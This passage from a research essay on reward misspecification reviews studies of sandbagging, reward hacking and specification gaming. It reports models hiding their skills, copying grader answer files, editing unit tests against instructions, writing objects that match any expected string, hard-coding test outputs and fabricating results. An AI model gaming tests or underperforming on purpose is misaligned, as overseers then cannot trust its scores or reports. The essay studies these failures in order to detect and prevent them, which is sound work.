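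Fine-tuning was much more effective. Given permission to train the models and 80 more hours, the team saw Cedar's scores jump after a single demonstration and correctly identified it. The team still got only two of five right, partly because it ran out of time to try the method on the security puzzles. A later analysis found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on those puzzles by about 35 points, but the skill Oak was holding back accounted for only 13, so some of the gain must have been new learning. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

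That ambiguity is a serious problem for anyone trying to catch a sandbagging model, but it should trouble a reward writer less. She wants to know what the agent may do after training on her reward, and if one example is enough to teach a skill, that training may well teach it too. Her difficulty is that she has to choose the demonstration, and the garden designer would not think to steer the robot over the border as an example. Demonstrations from other tests helped with Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but the ones the researchers tried did not bring out Oak's one hidden skill.

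An earlier comparison of methods, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), also favoured fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that, in that comparison, prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden skills, but only fine-tuning worked when the skill was writing code. It also reports that adding a fixed amount to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, failed.

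Le and colleagues tried a different edit. They found the direction in which a model's activations differ between its honest and underperforming states, then set the value along that direction to its honest-state value. On multiple-choice questions, this closed between 94% and 101% of the accuracy gap between the two states in eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about three fifths of the way, then rose sharply. On three locked models from *The Elicitation Game*, the edit closed 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap. It also recovered some coding skill, more reliably in models specialised for code. It failed on models with another kind of lock, called circuit-breaking, which disrupts the activations again at every step.

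The method needs a few examples of the model working at full strength. Researchers who made the model underperform have these examples, but a designer who doesn't suspect underperformance will not. Examples from one subject can help with another, as when an edit fitted on school science questions also brought out withheld knowledge about hazardous biology and computer attacks. However, an edit fitted on one model does not work on another that came to underperform in a different way, such as through fine-tuning rather than instructions.

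In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied four language models instructed to answer wrongly. Under these instructions, some attention heads, the parts of a model that combine information from different words, became less coordinated with the groups they normally work in. Switching those heads off restored part of the lost score, and more than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did. When the models were answering honestly, switching the heads off lowered their scores by at most 1.25 points.

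Someone deliberately made all these models underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that such locks may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model arrives at through its own reasoning, because that model could adapt to the tester's methods. But it might also leave traces of its reasoning for testers to read. Both of Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models also came from the same original model. The success of fine-tuning is good evidence that low scores can hide recoverable skill, but weaker evidence that a single demonstration would always recover it.

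### What a sample of transcripts can miss

A test can miss a behaviour because it is rare, even if the model hides nothing. Suppose an agent finds an exploit in 1 of every 10,000 episodes, and the designer reads the full transcripts of 200 episodes before training starts. The chance that none of them contains the exploit is 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 0.98. If the agent then trains for 100,000 episodes and the rate stays the same, it will find the exploit ten times on average, and the chance that it finds it at least once is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99995.

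| How often the exploit occurs | Chance of at least one in 200 transcripts | Chance of at least one in 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 87% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 63% |

The designer spent days on an honest review but learned very little from it about rare events. Two hundred clean transcripts are strong evidence only against exploits that occur more than about 1.5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 10,000 episodes, she would have to read about 30,000 transcripts. The learning algorithm, however, uses every episode to adjust the agent's future behaviour. An exploit that gets more reward than honest work becomes more frequent once the agent has met it, although whether ten encounters are enough depends on the algorithm.

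The calculation assumes that episodes are independent and that a reader recognises the exploit on sight. The second assumption is optimistic. Kouremetis and colleagues searched their transcripts for cheating with a language model, which missed signs of it in those longer than 100 messages. They added an automatic search for suspicious commands, a second review by the model and a human check of the disputed cases. If readers catch only half of the exploits in the transcripts they read, 200 transcripts give only as much assurance as the calculation assigns to 100.

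Reading the highest-scoring episodes first would help designers find an exploit if it earned an exceptionally high score, but not if the test were pass/fail, because an exploit that passes gets the same full marks as a genuine solution.

### Searching for exploits before training

A designer can improve those odds by making the exploit more common in the sample. If an agent told to look for shortcuts finds this one in 1 of 100 episodes instead of 1 of 10,000, a sample of 200 transcripts has an 87% chance of including it. The designer can also search over the environments where the agent will work. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that picks test environments likely to expose faults in a driving reward. In simulation, it improved the reward faster than choosing environments at random or by apparent difficulty. One useful environment was a nearly empty road with two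 other cars, which a designer choosing by hand would probably have skipped as too easy. The reward led the automated car to crash there.

Zeng and colleagues used the search to repair the verifier. They first moved it to a separate workspace that the agent couldn't reach. One model then attacked the verifier with access to its code, and another patched the flaws this exposed. Each patch had to pass a review, and the patched verifier had to accept a set of known honest solutions and leave the task solvable for a model starting from scratch. The attacks and patches continued for up to fifteen rounds.

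Repeated testing matters because closing one loophole can leave others open. In one task, an agent had to set up a virtual computer display, and models found three ways to fake it: empty packages, a dummy process with the right name, and a replacement program that printed the expected answer.

The repairs were tested on Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one that made them. Its success rate at exploiting the verifier fell from 69.9% to 12.1% when it could not see the verifier's code, and from 99.3% to 63.1% when it could. Its honest success rate barely changed, from 93.1% to 91.2%. Without the checks on each patch, honest success fell to 71.2% because some patches rejected correct work.

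The remaining 63.1% should concern anyone who plans to train an agent where it can read the grading code. The sampling problem also applies to the repaired tasks. Of the 295 tasks that Opus 5 could exploit at first, 201 had no successful attack in three attempts after the repair. A verifier that can still be exploited in one attempt out of five would pass that check about half the time.

### Hardening the environment

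Some of these repairs change the world so that the designer's belief becomes true. If she raises the stone border until the robot cannot climb it, her original reward works as she intended. *Hardening* an environment means closing off shortcuts this way, and it requires no change to the reward formula.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured the effect of hardening the environment on 13 language models doing multi-step jobs such as searching logs and speeding up code. In one job, the model o3 was supposed to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, but it found a folder containing the grader's list of answers and copied the list. The hardened environment hid such files, protected the grading code, checked each step of the work and randomised intermediate results. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate stayed about the same (83.2%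 before and 82.8% after).

Those figures are lower bounds, because fixed rules detected the exploits and could have missed new kinds. Thaman also expects hardening to yield less as models find subtler shortcuts. When the tasks required more honest effort but offered the same shortcuts, the exploit rate rose in all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had used no exploits on the standard tasks, and their rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2%. Each of those two increases is small enough to be chance, but the rise across all 13 models is too consistent to be. A designer who finds no exploits on easy tasks has therefore learned little about how the agent will behave on hard ones.

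### Planted loopholes

Hardening removes loopholes, but a designer may also want to know how readily her agent would use one. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added loopholes to 21 text-based games. In some games, the loophole was either a file containing the solution or a bug in the published rules code. In two-player games, the agent could find a file with its opponent's instructions or one that let it insert text into what the opponent read. Because the researchers knew where each loophole was, a program could record every use of it without anyone reading transcripts. A designer can therefore run the check on as many episodes as her budget allows.

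Averaged across 12 models, 17.2% of test runs, each consisting of three games, included an exploit. The rate was 34.8% for the bugs and 3.8% for inserting text into the opponent's view. It generally rose as the games became harder. An explicit ban on hacking lowered the rate, but not to zero.

The length of the test also mattered. When Roth and colleagues had three models play ten word games in a row and let them remember earlier games, the first exploit often came only after several games. Once a model had used an exploit, it nearly always did so again. In a test of only one game, some of these models would have appeared to play honestly.

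Planted loopholes show how an agent treats weaknesses that someone already knows about, but they can't reveal unknown ones. Exploitation rates also vary widely between types of loophole, which suggests that the rate for one type is a poor guide to the rate for another. The method also needs an environment free of other bugs, and an agent that opens a file may be curious rather than trying to cheat. Planted loopholes could also be used to test reviewers. If a designer plants 50 exploits in a batch of transcripts and her reviewers find 30, she can estimate that they miss about 40% of real exploits of a similar kind.

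### Testing again as training proceeds

Every result so far describes an agent at one moment, but training changes the agent. An exploit that occurred once in 10,000 episodes at the start may occur once in 100 after the agent has earned reward from it a few times. A review of 200 transcripts would have a 2% chance of including the exploit at the start and an 87% chance later. By then the agent has begun to learn the exploit, so the designer may have to restore an earlier version of the agent as well as fix the reward.

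A list of known exploits goes out of date, so repeating the original test is not enough. Before Zeng and colleagues changed their environments, hints about published exploits raised Opus 5's success rate from 69.9% to 95.4%. After they moved the verifier out of reach, the model's success rate was lower with the hints (18.3%) than without them (30.1%), so a tester who relied on the old list would have underestimated the remaining danger. A retest should therefore include a new search for exploits by the current version of the agent, with at least the tools, access and number of attempts it will have in training. Zeng and colleagues propose running their cycle of attack and repair alongside training, so that the verifier improves as the agent does, but they leave the experiment to future work.

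## When the agent can do more than the designer supposed

The garden designer's reward would have served her well if the robot had been a worse learner. Suppose it can climb the stone border only with a run-up from the right angle, and suppose she would give up 50 points to avoid one trip across the flowers. It then has at least four ways to reach the shed:

| Policy | Proxy reward | Value to the designer | Skill it needs |
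|---|---|---|---|
| Wander until it bumps into the shed | −40 | −40 | None |
| Go round the edge of the lawn | −20 | −20 | Following an edge |
| Take the path | −12 | −12 | Recognising the path |
| Drive over the border | −7 | −57 | A run-up from the right angle |

An agent uses the policy with the highest proxy reward among those it can find. As its skill grows, it can find more policies, so the highest proxy reward it can get never falls. The value to the designer can fall, and here it goes from −40 to −20 to −12 and then drops to −57. The route over the border always earned the highest proxy reward, but the weaker robots couldn't find it.

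Up to the third row, score and value are equal, so a designer who checks the robot after every upgrade keeps finding evidence that her reward is right. Her belief that the robot won't cross the border is also true of the first three robots. It becomes false when the robot improves further, even though the reward and the garden haven't changed. She needs a true belief about the agent that training will eventually produce, but she can only test the agent she has now.

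### Varying the skill and keeping the reward

Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt studied this effect systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulations: cars on a highway, a government responding to Covid-19, an insulin controller for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these simulations, with three types of error. Some rewards were misweighted, like the earlier example of acceleration in traffic. Others had an *ontological* error, which means they used the wrong quantity to capture the right concept, such as average speed in place of average commute time. The rest had a *scope* error, which means they covered too small an area, as when a city monitors speed only on highways and pushes the congestion onto local streets.

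The researchers then made the agents more capable in four ways. Mostly they enlarged the neural network that chose the actions, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also trained the Riverraid agent for longer, let the cars control their acceleration more finely, and gave the Covid controller better information by testing more of the population. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five cases, it fell abruptly at some level of skill, and the agents' behaviour visibly changed. The researchers call this a *phase transition*.

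In the clearest example, the designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. The agent controls a car on the ramp to a busy highway. Small networks merged the car into traffic, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the people on the ramp were stuck. A designer who uses speed as a proxy for commute time is assuming that cars will merge. She would probably reward something else if she knew the agent could refuse to, so this looks like a belief error.

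The other cases are harder to classify. The larger Covid networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the public could see few signs of illness at the time. The proxy ignored the political damage. A designer who expected restrictions to come only after hospitals filled up might have seen no political damage to include, while one who never thought about politics would have made a value error. The larger insulin networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall, even after counting the savings from fewer emergency visits. If the designer forgot that patients pay for insulin, knowing more about the controller would not have corrected the mistake.

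The researchers planted all nine flaws on purpose, so their results show how an agent's skill affects its behavior under a flawed reward, but not how often designers' false beliefs cause such flaws.

In most of the environments, the proxy rose and fell with what the designer wanted, even where the agents went wrong, so checking for this correlation can miss a bad proxy. Speed, used in place of commute time, was the only proxy with a negative correlation. The correlation was also lower for trained agents than for agents at the very start of training, so an early check makes a proxy look better than it is.

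More skill did not lower the true reward with the other four proxies. One rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, when the true reward was the game score. Better agents shot less but flew further and collected points at checkpoints, so both rewards rose. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, which let them survive without shooting.

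The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller network whose behaviour people had already approved. One detector had an 88% chance of ranking a bad Covid policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one. On one of the traffic tasks, the figure was 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The networks were tiny by present standards (one of the approved ones had a single hidden layer of four units), so the experiments are better evidence that abrupt changes happen than of where they will happen in a large model.

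### Ability and inclination in language models

The agents in those simulations did whatever scored best among the things they had learned to do. A language model may be able to exploit a loophole and still not do so, so a rise in exploitation can come from more ability, more inclination or both.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared models before and after *reasoning training*, which is reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through problems at length before answering. The study used four pairs of models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek V3 and R1, in which a developer had trained the first model further to make the second. Each model did eight kinds of task with a loophole. The rate of specification gaming was 32% to 170% higher after reasoning training, so a model that gamed 10%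 of tasks before would game between 13% and 27% afterwards. The smallest rise was in the OLMo pair, whose "before" model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of two other reasoning models.

Some of the increase plainly comes from greater ability. In a data-entry task, the model has to summarise several texts, but one of the files is empty. The grading program checks only the format of the answers, so a model can pass by inventing a summary for the empty file. Before reasoning training, some of the models had trouble getting that far, so they could not use the exploit. The average rise was 301% across the coding tasks, which include this one, compared with 43% on the other tasks.

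Two of the eight settings are multiple-choice questions that take almost no skill to exploit. In one, the model reads in the prompt that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer, and it games the task by choosing that answer. Averaged over the models, gaming rose in seven of the eight settings, so it rose in at least one of these two, and greater ability explains little of that increase. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not see how developers had trained the leading models, so they can't say whether models become more inclined to game tasks because training rewarded similar exploits or because of the style of reasoning training teaches.

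They also varied how much reasoning a model could do on each task, which changes its ability without further training. All six models gamed more at high effort than at low effort, although the margins of error overlapped for three. But two Claude models gamed at least as often with reasoning switched off as at any other setting.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two explanations more directly. Each of its agent tasks implies that the model should do honest work, but contains a planted clue that leads to a way of cheating. In one, a model designs a protein so that a manager can judge the model's ability, and an old log file reveals where a colleague's accepted designs are. The researchers count opening the colleague's file as cheating, but not seeing the log. The rate of cheating is roughly the chance of finding the clue multiplied by the chance of acting on it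 once found. A model that finds 40% of the clues and acts on half of them will cheat 20% of the time, as will one that finds 80% and acts on a quarter of them.

On 69 matched examples from four kinds of task, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also acted on a smaller share of the clues they found. Taken at face value, both ability and inclination have grown. The results for individual tasks are less uniform:

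| Task | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a protein | 5% | 70% | 0% | 100% |
| Preparing documents for a client | 30% | 55% | 5% | 40% |
| Creative writing | 95% | 35% | 53% | 100% |
| Drawing competition | 10% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Each figure comes from about twenty episodes or fewer, so small differences mean little. But GPT-6 Astra cheated far less than GPT-5 at creative writing, even though it is a much stronger model. Across all ten categories, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least of the nine current agents, at 11%, and Grok 4.7 cheated most, at 78%. A developer can evidently make a model more capable without making it cheat at every opportunity.

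When Phan and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to solve the problem themselves and submit their own work, GPT-6 Astra's average fell from 47% to 4% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46% to 16%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose slightly, from 75% to 80%. The added sentence didn't reduce the models' ability, so the two drops also point to inclination.

Finding a clue depends on inclination as well as ability, because a model inclined to look for shortcuts will search more folders. Several of the checking programs accept only the planted answer, so honest work fails however good it is. Claude Opus 5 had seven protein designs rejected, wrote that it should not look at the colleague's file, and opened it in its next command. These rates therefore describe what agents do after honest work has failed, and a stronger agent gets no credit for an honest answer that a fair checker would have accepted.

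The distinction between ability and inclination matters less to a designer during training, because an agent that can find an exploit may become inclined to use it after being rewarded for doing so. After training, an agent may keep the ability but seldom use it.

### When more skill helps

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. The researchers gave coding agents 30 large programming jobs, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not tests that combined them. Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, but weaker models did worse on the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores, which the researchers use to measure reward hacking, was therefore larger for weaker models.

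Much of that gap comes from incompetence. In a typical case, an agent writes a database in which each command works alone but fails when combined with others. Deliberate tricks were rare. In one extreme case, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line lookup table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected for high visible scores, so it kept the table.

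These results are consistent with the traffic experiment if what matters is whether good behaviour can earn the top score. A correct compiler passes every visible test, so no trick can score higher, and an agent that can write such a compiler has less need of a lookup table. On the highway, every policy that lets the car merge has a lower average speed than one that leaves it on the ramp. More skill does harm when a bad policy scores higher than every good one. If a good policy ties for the top score, more skill can help the agent find it but doesn't guarantee that the agent will choose it.

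### Answer keys that are less accurate than the agent

A designer who grades an agent's answers against a key believes that the key is right when the two disagree. That belief depends on the agent's ability as well as the key's accuracy, so it can become false as the agent improves, even if the key stays the same.

Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong. If an agent gets half the questions wrong, only about 5% of its answers that are marked wrong will actually be correct. If the agent improves until it gets only 2% of the questions wrong, about 71% of its answers that are marked wrong will be correct, and the error will be in the key. (This assumes that the agent's mistakes and the key's are independent, and that the two never give the same wrong answer.)

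On some physics tests, leading models can already do more than a designer might suppose. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers showed that two questions had left a convention open, so the grading key accepts each convention the agents chose.

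Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check six widely used tests. On the three tests based on public exercises, they examined 152 cases that the graders had marked wrong and attributed four to the model's own errors. The rest came from faulty questions, answer keys or grading programs. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key gave the equivalent √6P/18. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% on one test written by experts and from 32% to 88% on another.

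The corrected scores partly reflect easier comparisons, because the researchers dropped many flawed questions, cutting the first of those two tests from 202 questions to 116. On four of the six tests, the physicists also looked only at questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so they would have missed any case where the model and the answer key made the same mistake.

Neither study trained a model on a faulty key, but the garden table suggests what could happen. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, an agent that always gives the true answer scores 95%, while one that predicts the key's answers, mistakes included, scores 100%. A weak agent can do neither, and learning more physics will raise its score for a long time. Only an agent that has almost mastered the subject can gain by learning the key-writer's mistakes.

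### A theorem about rewarding outcomes

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how bad the results can be when the agent is as capable as possible. They study *consequentialist* rewards, which depend only on the outcome. In their setup, the designer fixes a proxy reward before the agent learns about the environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

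Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is the value of the best policy that someone could choose while knowing nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot with a random neural network, for example, will fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. The second is the value obtained when a fully capable agent pursues a random goal unrelated to the designer's wishes. The researchers expect this value to be far lower, because that agent may rearrange the world to suit its goal. A catastrophe is an average result below a threshold, V†, set between the two baselines.

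They measure how much the proxy reveals about the intended reward in bits, using a quantity called *mutual information*. It is the least amount of information that the designer would have to supply to produce such a proxy. Theorem 1 states that if the agent's average result is at or above V†, then

information in the proxy ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, ε).

Here p is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring it about. ε is small, and equals the value from pursuing an unrelated goal plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily a coin that lands heads with probability V† can be told apart from one that lands heads with probability ε. A proxy with less information than this leads the fully capable agent to catastrophe.

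A simplified case shows where the factor 1/p comes from. All possible outcomes are sorted at random into 1,000 groups, and only one group is attainable. The agent knows which one and picks the outcome in it with the highest proxy reward. The designer doesn't know, so her proxy has to rank a good outcome first in most of the groups, since any of them could be the attainable one. Steering the choice within one group takes about D bits, so doing it for all 1,000 takes about 1,000 × D bits.

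The theorem also requires that what the designer values be independent of what is attainable, and that the value of one outcome be independent of the value of another. The second condition is very strong, since a person who dislikes one blackout probably dislikes them all. Theorem 2 relaxes it by letting the designer sort outcomes into groups of equal value, so that she judges each group only once. The factor then depends on how attainable a whole group is. Marklund and colleagues argue that the factor would still be enormous, on the assumption that the outcomes within a group are about equally attainable. But a group as broad as "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt" would contain something attainable in nearly every environment. If such groups exist, 1/p is close to 1 and the bound is much weaker.

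The size of the bound also depends heavily on ε. If V† is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With an attainability of one in a million, the designer has to supply at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is feasible. The researchers, however, suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. For D to reach a terabyte, ε would need trillions of zeros after the decimal point. Good outcomes may be that rare among all possible arrangements of the world, but the theorem doesn't establish that they are.

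### What the theorem assumes about the designer

The proof assumes that, given the intended reward, the proxy is independent of the true environment. The proxy can reflect everything the designer wants, but it can't contain any information about the environment beyond what the intended reward already provides. This assumption fits a designer who knows nothing about what the agent can bring about, and also one with firm false beliefs, as long as her mistakes are unrelated to the true environment.

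Real designers know more than that. In the simplified case, a designer who knew which of the 1,000 groups was attainable would need about D bits, a thousandth of the original amount. If she could narrow it down to ten groups, she would need about ten times D. The theorem doesn't describe someone like the garden designer, who is right about the lawn, the path and the shed and wrong only about the border.

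The assumption also fits poorly with some methods the researchers want to cover, such as learning proxies from people's choices between recorded pieces of behaviour. If the recordings come from the environment where the agent will work, they show some of what is attainable there, and the proxy is no longer independent of it.

So the factor 1/p is partly due to the designer's ignorance of what the agent can do. Accurate beliefs would reduce that part, though the theorem doesn't show by how much, and they wouldn't eliminate it where the agent knows of possibilities that the designer has never imagined. In the researchers' example of a coding agent that runs a power grid, the proxy counts outages and passed safety tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then rewrites the simulator that runs the tests. The designer could have ruled out either trick if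 she had thought of it, but she would have to think of every such trick to rule them all out.

The other strong assumption is that the agent optimises perfectly. Theorem 3, which the researchers call Goldilocks' Law, drops it. The agent now starts from the best policies that someone could choose without any information, and a number λ, the *optimisation pressure*, limits how far it moves away from them. If some of those starting policies would in fact turn out better than others, then some proxy and some value of λ give a better average result than the starting policies, however few bits the designer can supply.

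The garden robot can illustrate the pattern. Let its untrained behaviour be wandering 70% of the time, going round the lawn 20%, taking the path 9.99% and crossing the border 0.01%. Under pressure λ, the chance of each policy is proportional to its starting chance times e^(λ × proxy reward):

| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of crossing the flowers | Average proxy reward | Average value to the designer |
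|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | −33.2 | −33.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | −14.8 | −14.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | −12.2 | −12.8 |
| 1 | 13% | −11.4 | −17.8 |
| 2 | 96% | −7.2 | −55.0 |

The proxy reward keeps rising, while the value to the designer peaks near λ = 0.5 and then falls sharply. In practice, developers limit optimization by keeping the trained model close to the original or stopping training early.

Theorem 3 shows only that some suitable proxy and level of pressure exist. It gives no method for finding them, and the improvement could be tiny. The best level also depends on how easily the agent can find the bad policy, which the designer has misjudged. If the untrained robot crossed the border 1% of the time instead of 0.01%, and took the path correspondingly less often, a pressure of 0.5 would give an average value of −37.6, which is worse than leaving the robot untrained.

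## When the agent can do less than the designer supposed

Suppose the garden designer also wants a daily record of rainfall. The robot has to photograph a gauge, read the dial and enter the figure in a log. A program compares the entry with the figure from a nearby weather station and awards 1 point if the two are close and 0 otherwise. The designer believes the robot reads the dial correctly nine times out of ten.

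The robot can make an honest attempt, which scores a point when the reading is right. It can write "unreadable", which scores nothing. Or it can make up a plausible figure without looking, which comes close enough 30% of the time. The expected reward for each choice depends on how good the camera is:

| Honest success rate | Honest attempt | Admission of failure | Made-up figure | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
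| 90% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | Honest attempt |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | Honest attempt |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | Made-up figure |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | Made-up figure |

Making up figures becomes the robot's best choice when honest attempts succeed less than 30% of the time, the rate at which made-up figures pass. The reward was sensible for the camera the designer thought the robot had, but if the lens is fogged, training will teach the robot to make up weather figures. The designer would want a robot that can't see to admit failure, but under this reward that is never the best choice.

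A robot that can tell when it has failed to read the dial can also try to read it first and make up a figure only when that fails. This earns 0.93 points a day with the good camera and 0.37 with the bad one, more than any single choice earns with either camera. So the incentive to fabricate exists even if the designer is right about the camera. Her mistake changes how often the robot acts on it, from one entry in ten to nine in ten.

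### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) deliberately sets the honest success rate to zero. It uses programming tasks from LiveCodeBench (short algorithm problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software with many files). Solutions to these tasks are judged by unit tests, which are small programs that check results. A language model altered the tests so that they contradicted the written task. In the "one-off" version, one expected result is wrong, so a test might require 3 where the correct answer is 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both the correct and the wrong result. A program can pass only by violating the task description, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate.

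The agents could read and edit the test files, but they were told not to change the tests. If the tests were flawed, the agents were supposed to stop and explain why. They had up to ten submissions and saw which tests had failed.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. The models passed the shorter LiveCodeBench problems much less often, with GPT-5 passing only 2.9% of the one-off ones. These models are from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. A designer who saw only the pass rates would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5 could do three quarters of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, all of which are impossible.

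Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the result needed to pass. Some solutions counted the test's calls to a function and gave a different answer on the second call. In one task, the tests required an error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 met both requirements by writing a new kind of object that counts as equal to any string.

In ImpossibleBench, models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. Thaman and Roth and colleagues found the opposite, that models used more exploits as the honest work got harder. The rainfall table suggests how both can be true. When a task is possible, difficulty lowers the honest success rate and makes cheating more attractive by comparison. In ImpossibleBench that rate is always zero, so difficulty can only make cheating harder. Zhong and colleagues suggest that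 a model may still need time to understand a complicated program before it can find a shortcut.

### Cheating or repair

An agent that finds a contradictory test may reasonably take it for a mistake, fix it, and disclose the fix. Phan and colleagues raise this objection to ImpossibleBench, and they kept obvious contradictions out of their own benchmark for this reason.

One published example supports them. An altered test required two references to the same Python class to be different objects. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the requirement and added a comment explaining why it made no sense. The comment was right and the change did not harm the user's program, but the model had broken an explicit instruction to leave the tests alone.

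The objection is stronger for some models than for others. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder was test editing, and some of those edits may have been repairs made openly. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their cases, and creating an object that equals every string is hard to describe as a repair.

The models' cheating rates also depended on how the task was worded. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks reached 92% under loose instructions and was 1% under strict ones. o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest version asked the models to "pass all tests", so some of what the benchmark counts as cheating there was following instructions. But both models' rates stayed above 85% when the researchers removed that request and left only the ban on changing tests.

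The distinction between cheating and repair matters for judging a model's character, but much less for training. An agent that fixes the test and an agent that rigs the program both pass, so the learning algorithm reinforces both, while an agent that stops and explains the problem gets no reward.

### Checking that tasks can be solved

The most direct remedy is to find impossible tasks before training. The designer runs a known correct solution through the grader, and if the solution fails, she repairs or drops the task. Zhong and colleagues did this with SWE-bench, removing tasks whose original solution failed in their setup. They then used the check in reverse, keeping an altered test only if the original solution failed it. They couldn't do the same for LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions.

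A correct solution shows that somebody can do the task, but not that this agent can. Reading the rainfall gauge would pass the check easily, since the designer can walk out and do it herself. To find out whether the robot can read the gauge, she has to compare its entries with its photographs, because an entry that matches the weather station may still be a guess.

### Letting the agent decline

A designer who can't find every impossible task can let the agent stop and report one. Zhong and colleagues let the models end a task by submitting a phrase that flagged it for human attention. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less, possibly because a model won't flag a task if it treats the test as faulty and corrects it.

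Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried a similar option in two kinds of task, including the data-entry job with the empty file, where an invented summary passes. They counted an invented summary as gaming only if the model left no note in its results that the file was missing. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading code and then made up a summary. When the researchers told models to skip any task they could not solve, the gaming rate fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. The rates fell even though the researchers also wrote in the prompt that the grader would look for an answer to every task.

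The other kind of task was a programming problem with one faulty unit test. The models had three attempts, and after each they saw the expected and actual results. The option to bail out worked less well on this task. An empty file is easy to recognize, but a failed test usually means that the program is wrong, so a model may keep changing its program until the test passes. Across both kinds of task, the option greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, but the other models gamed the tasks as often as before or slightly more.

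In both studies the models were allowed to decline but got no reward for it. Permission alone was often enough to get fully trained models to decline, perhaps because they inferred from it what the user wanted. It would probably have less effect during training. In the rainfall log, for example, "unreadable" scores 0 whether or not the designer permits it, while a made-up figure averages 0.3.

### Paying for an admission

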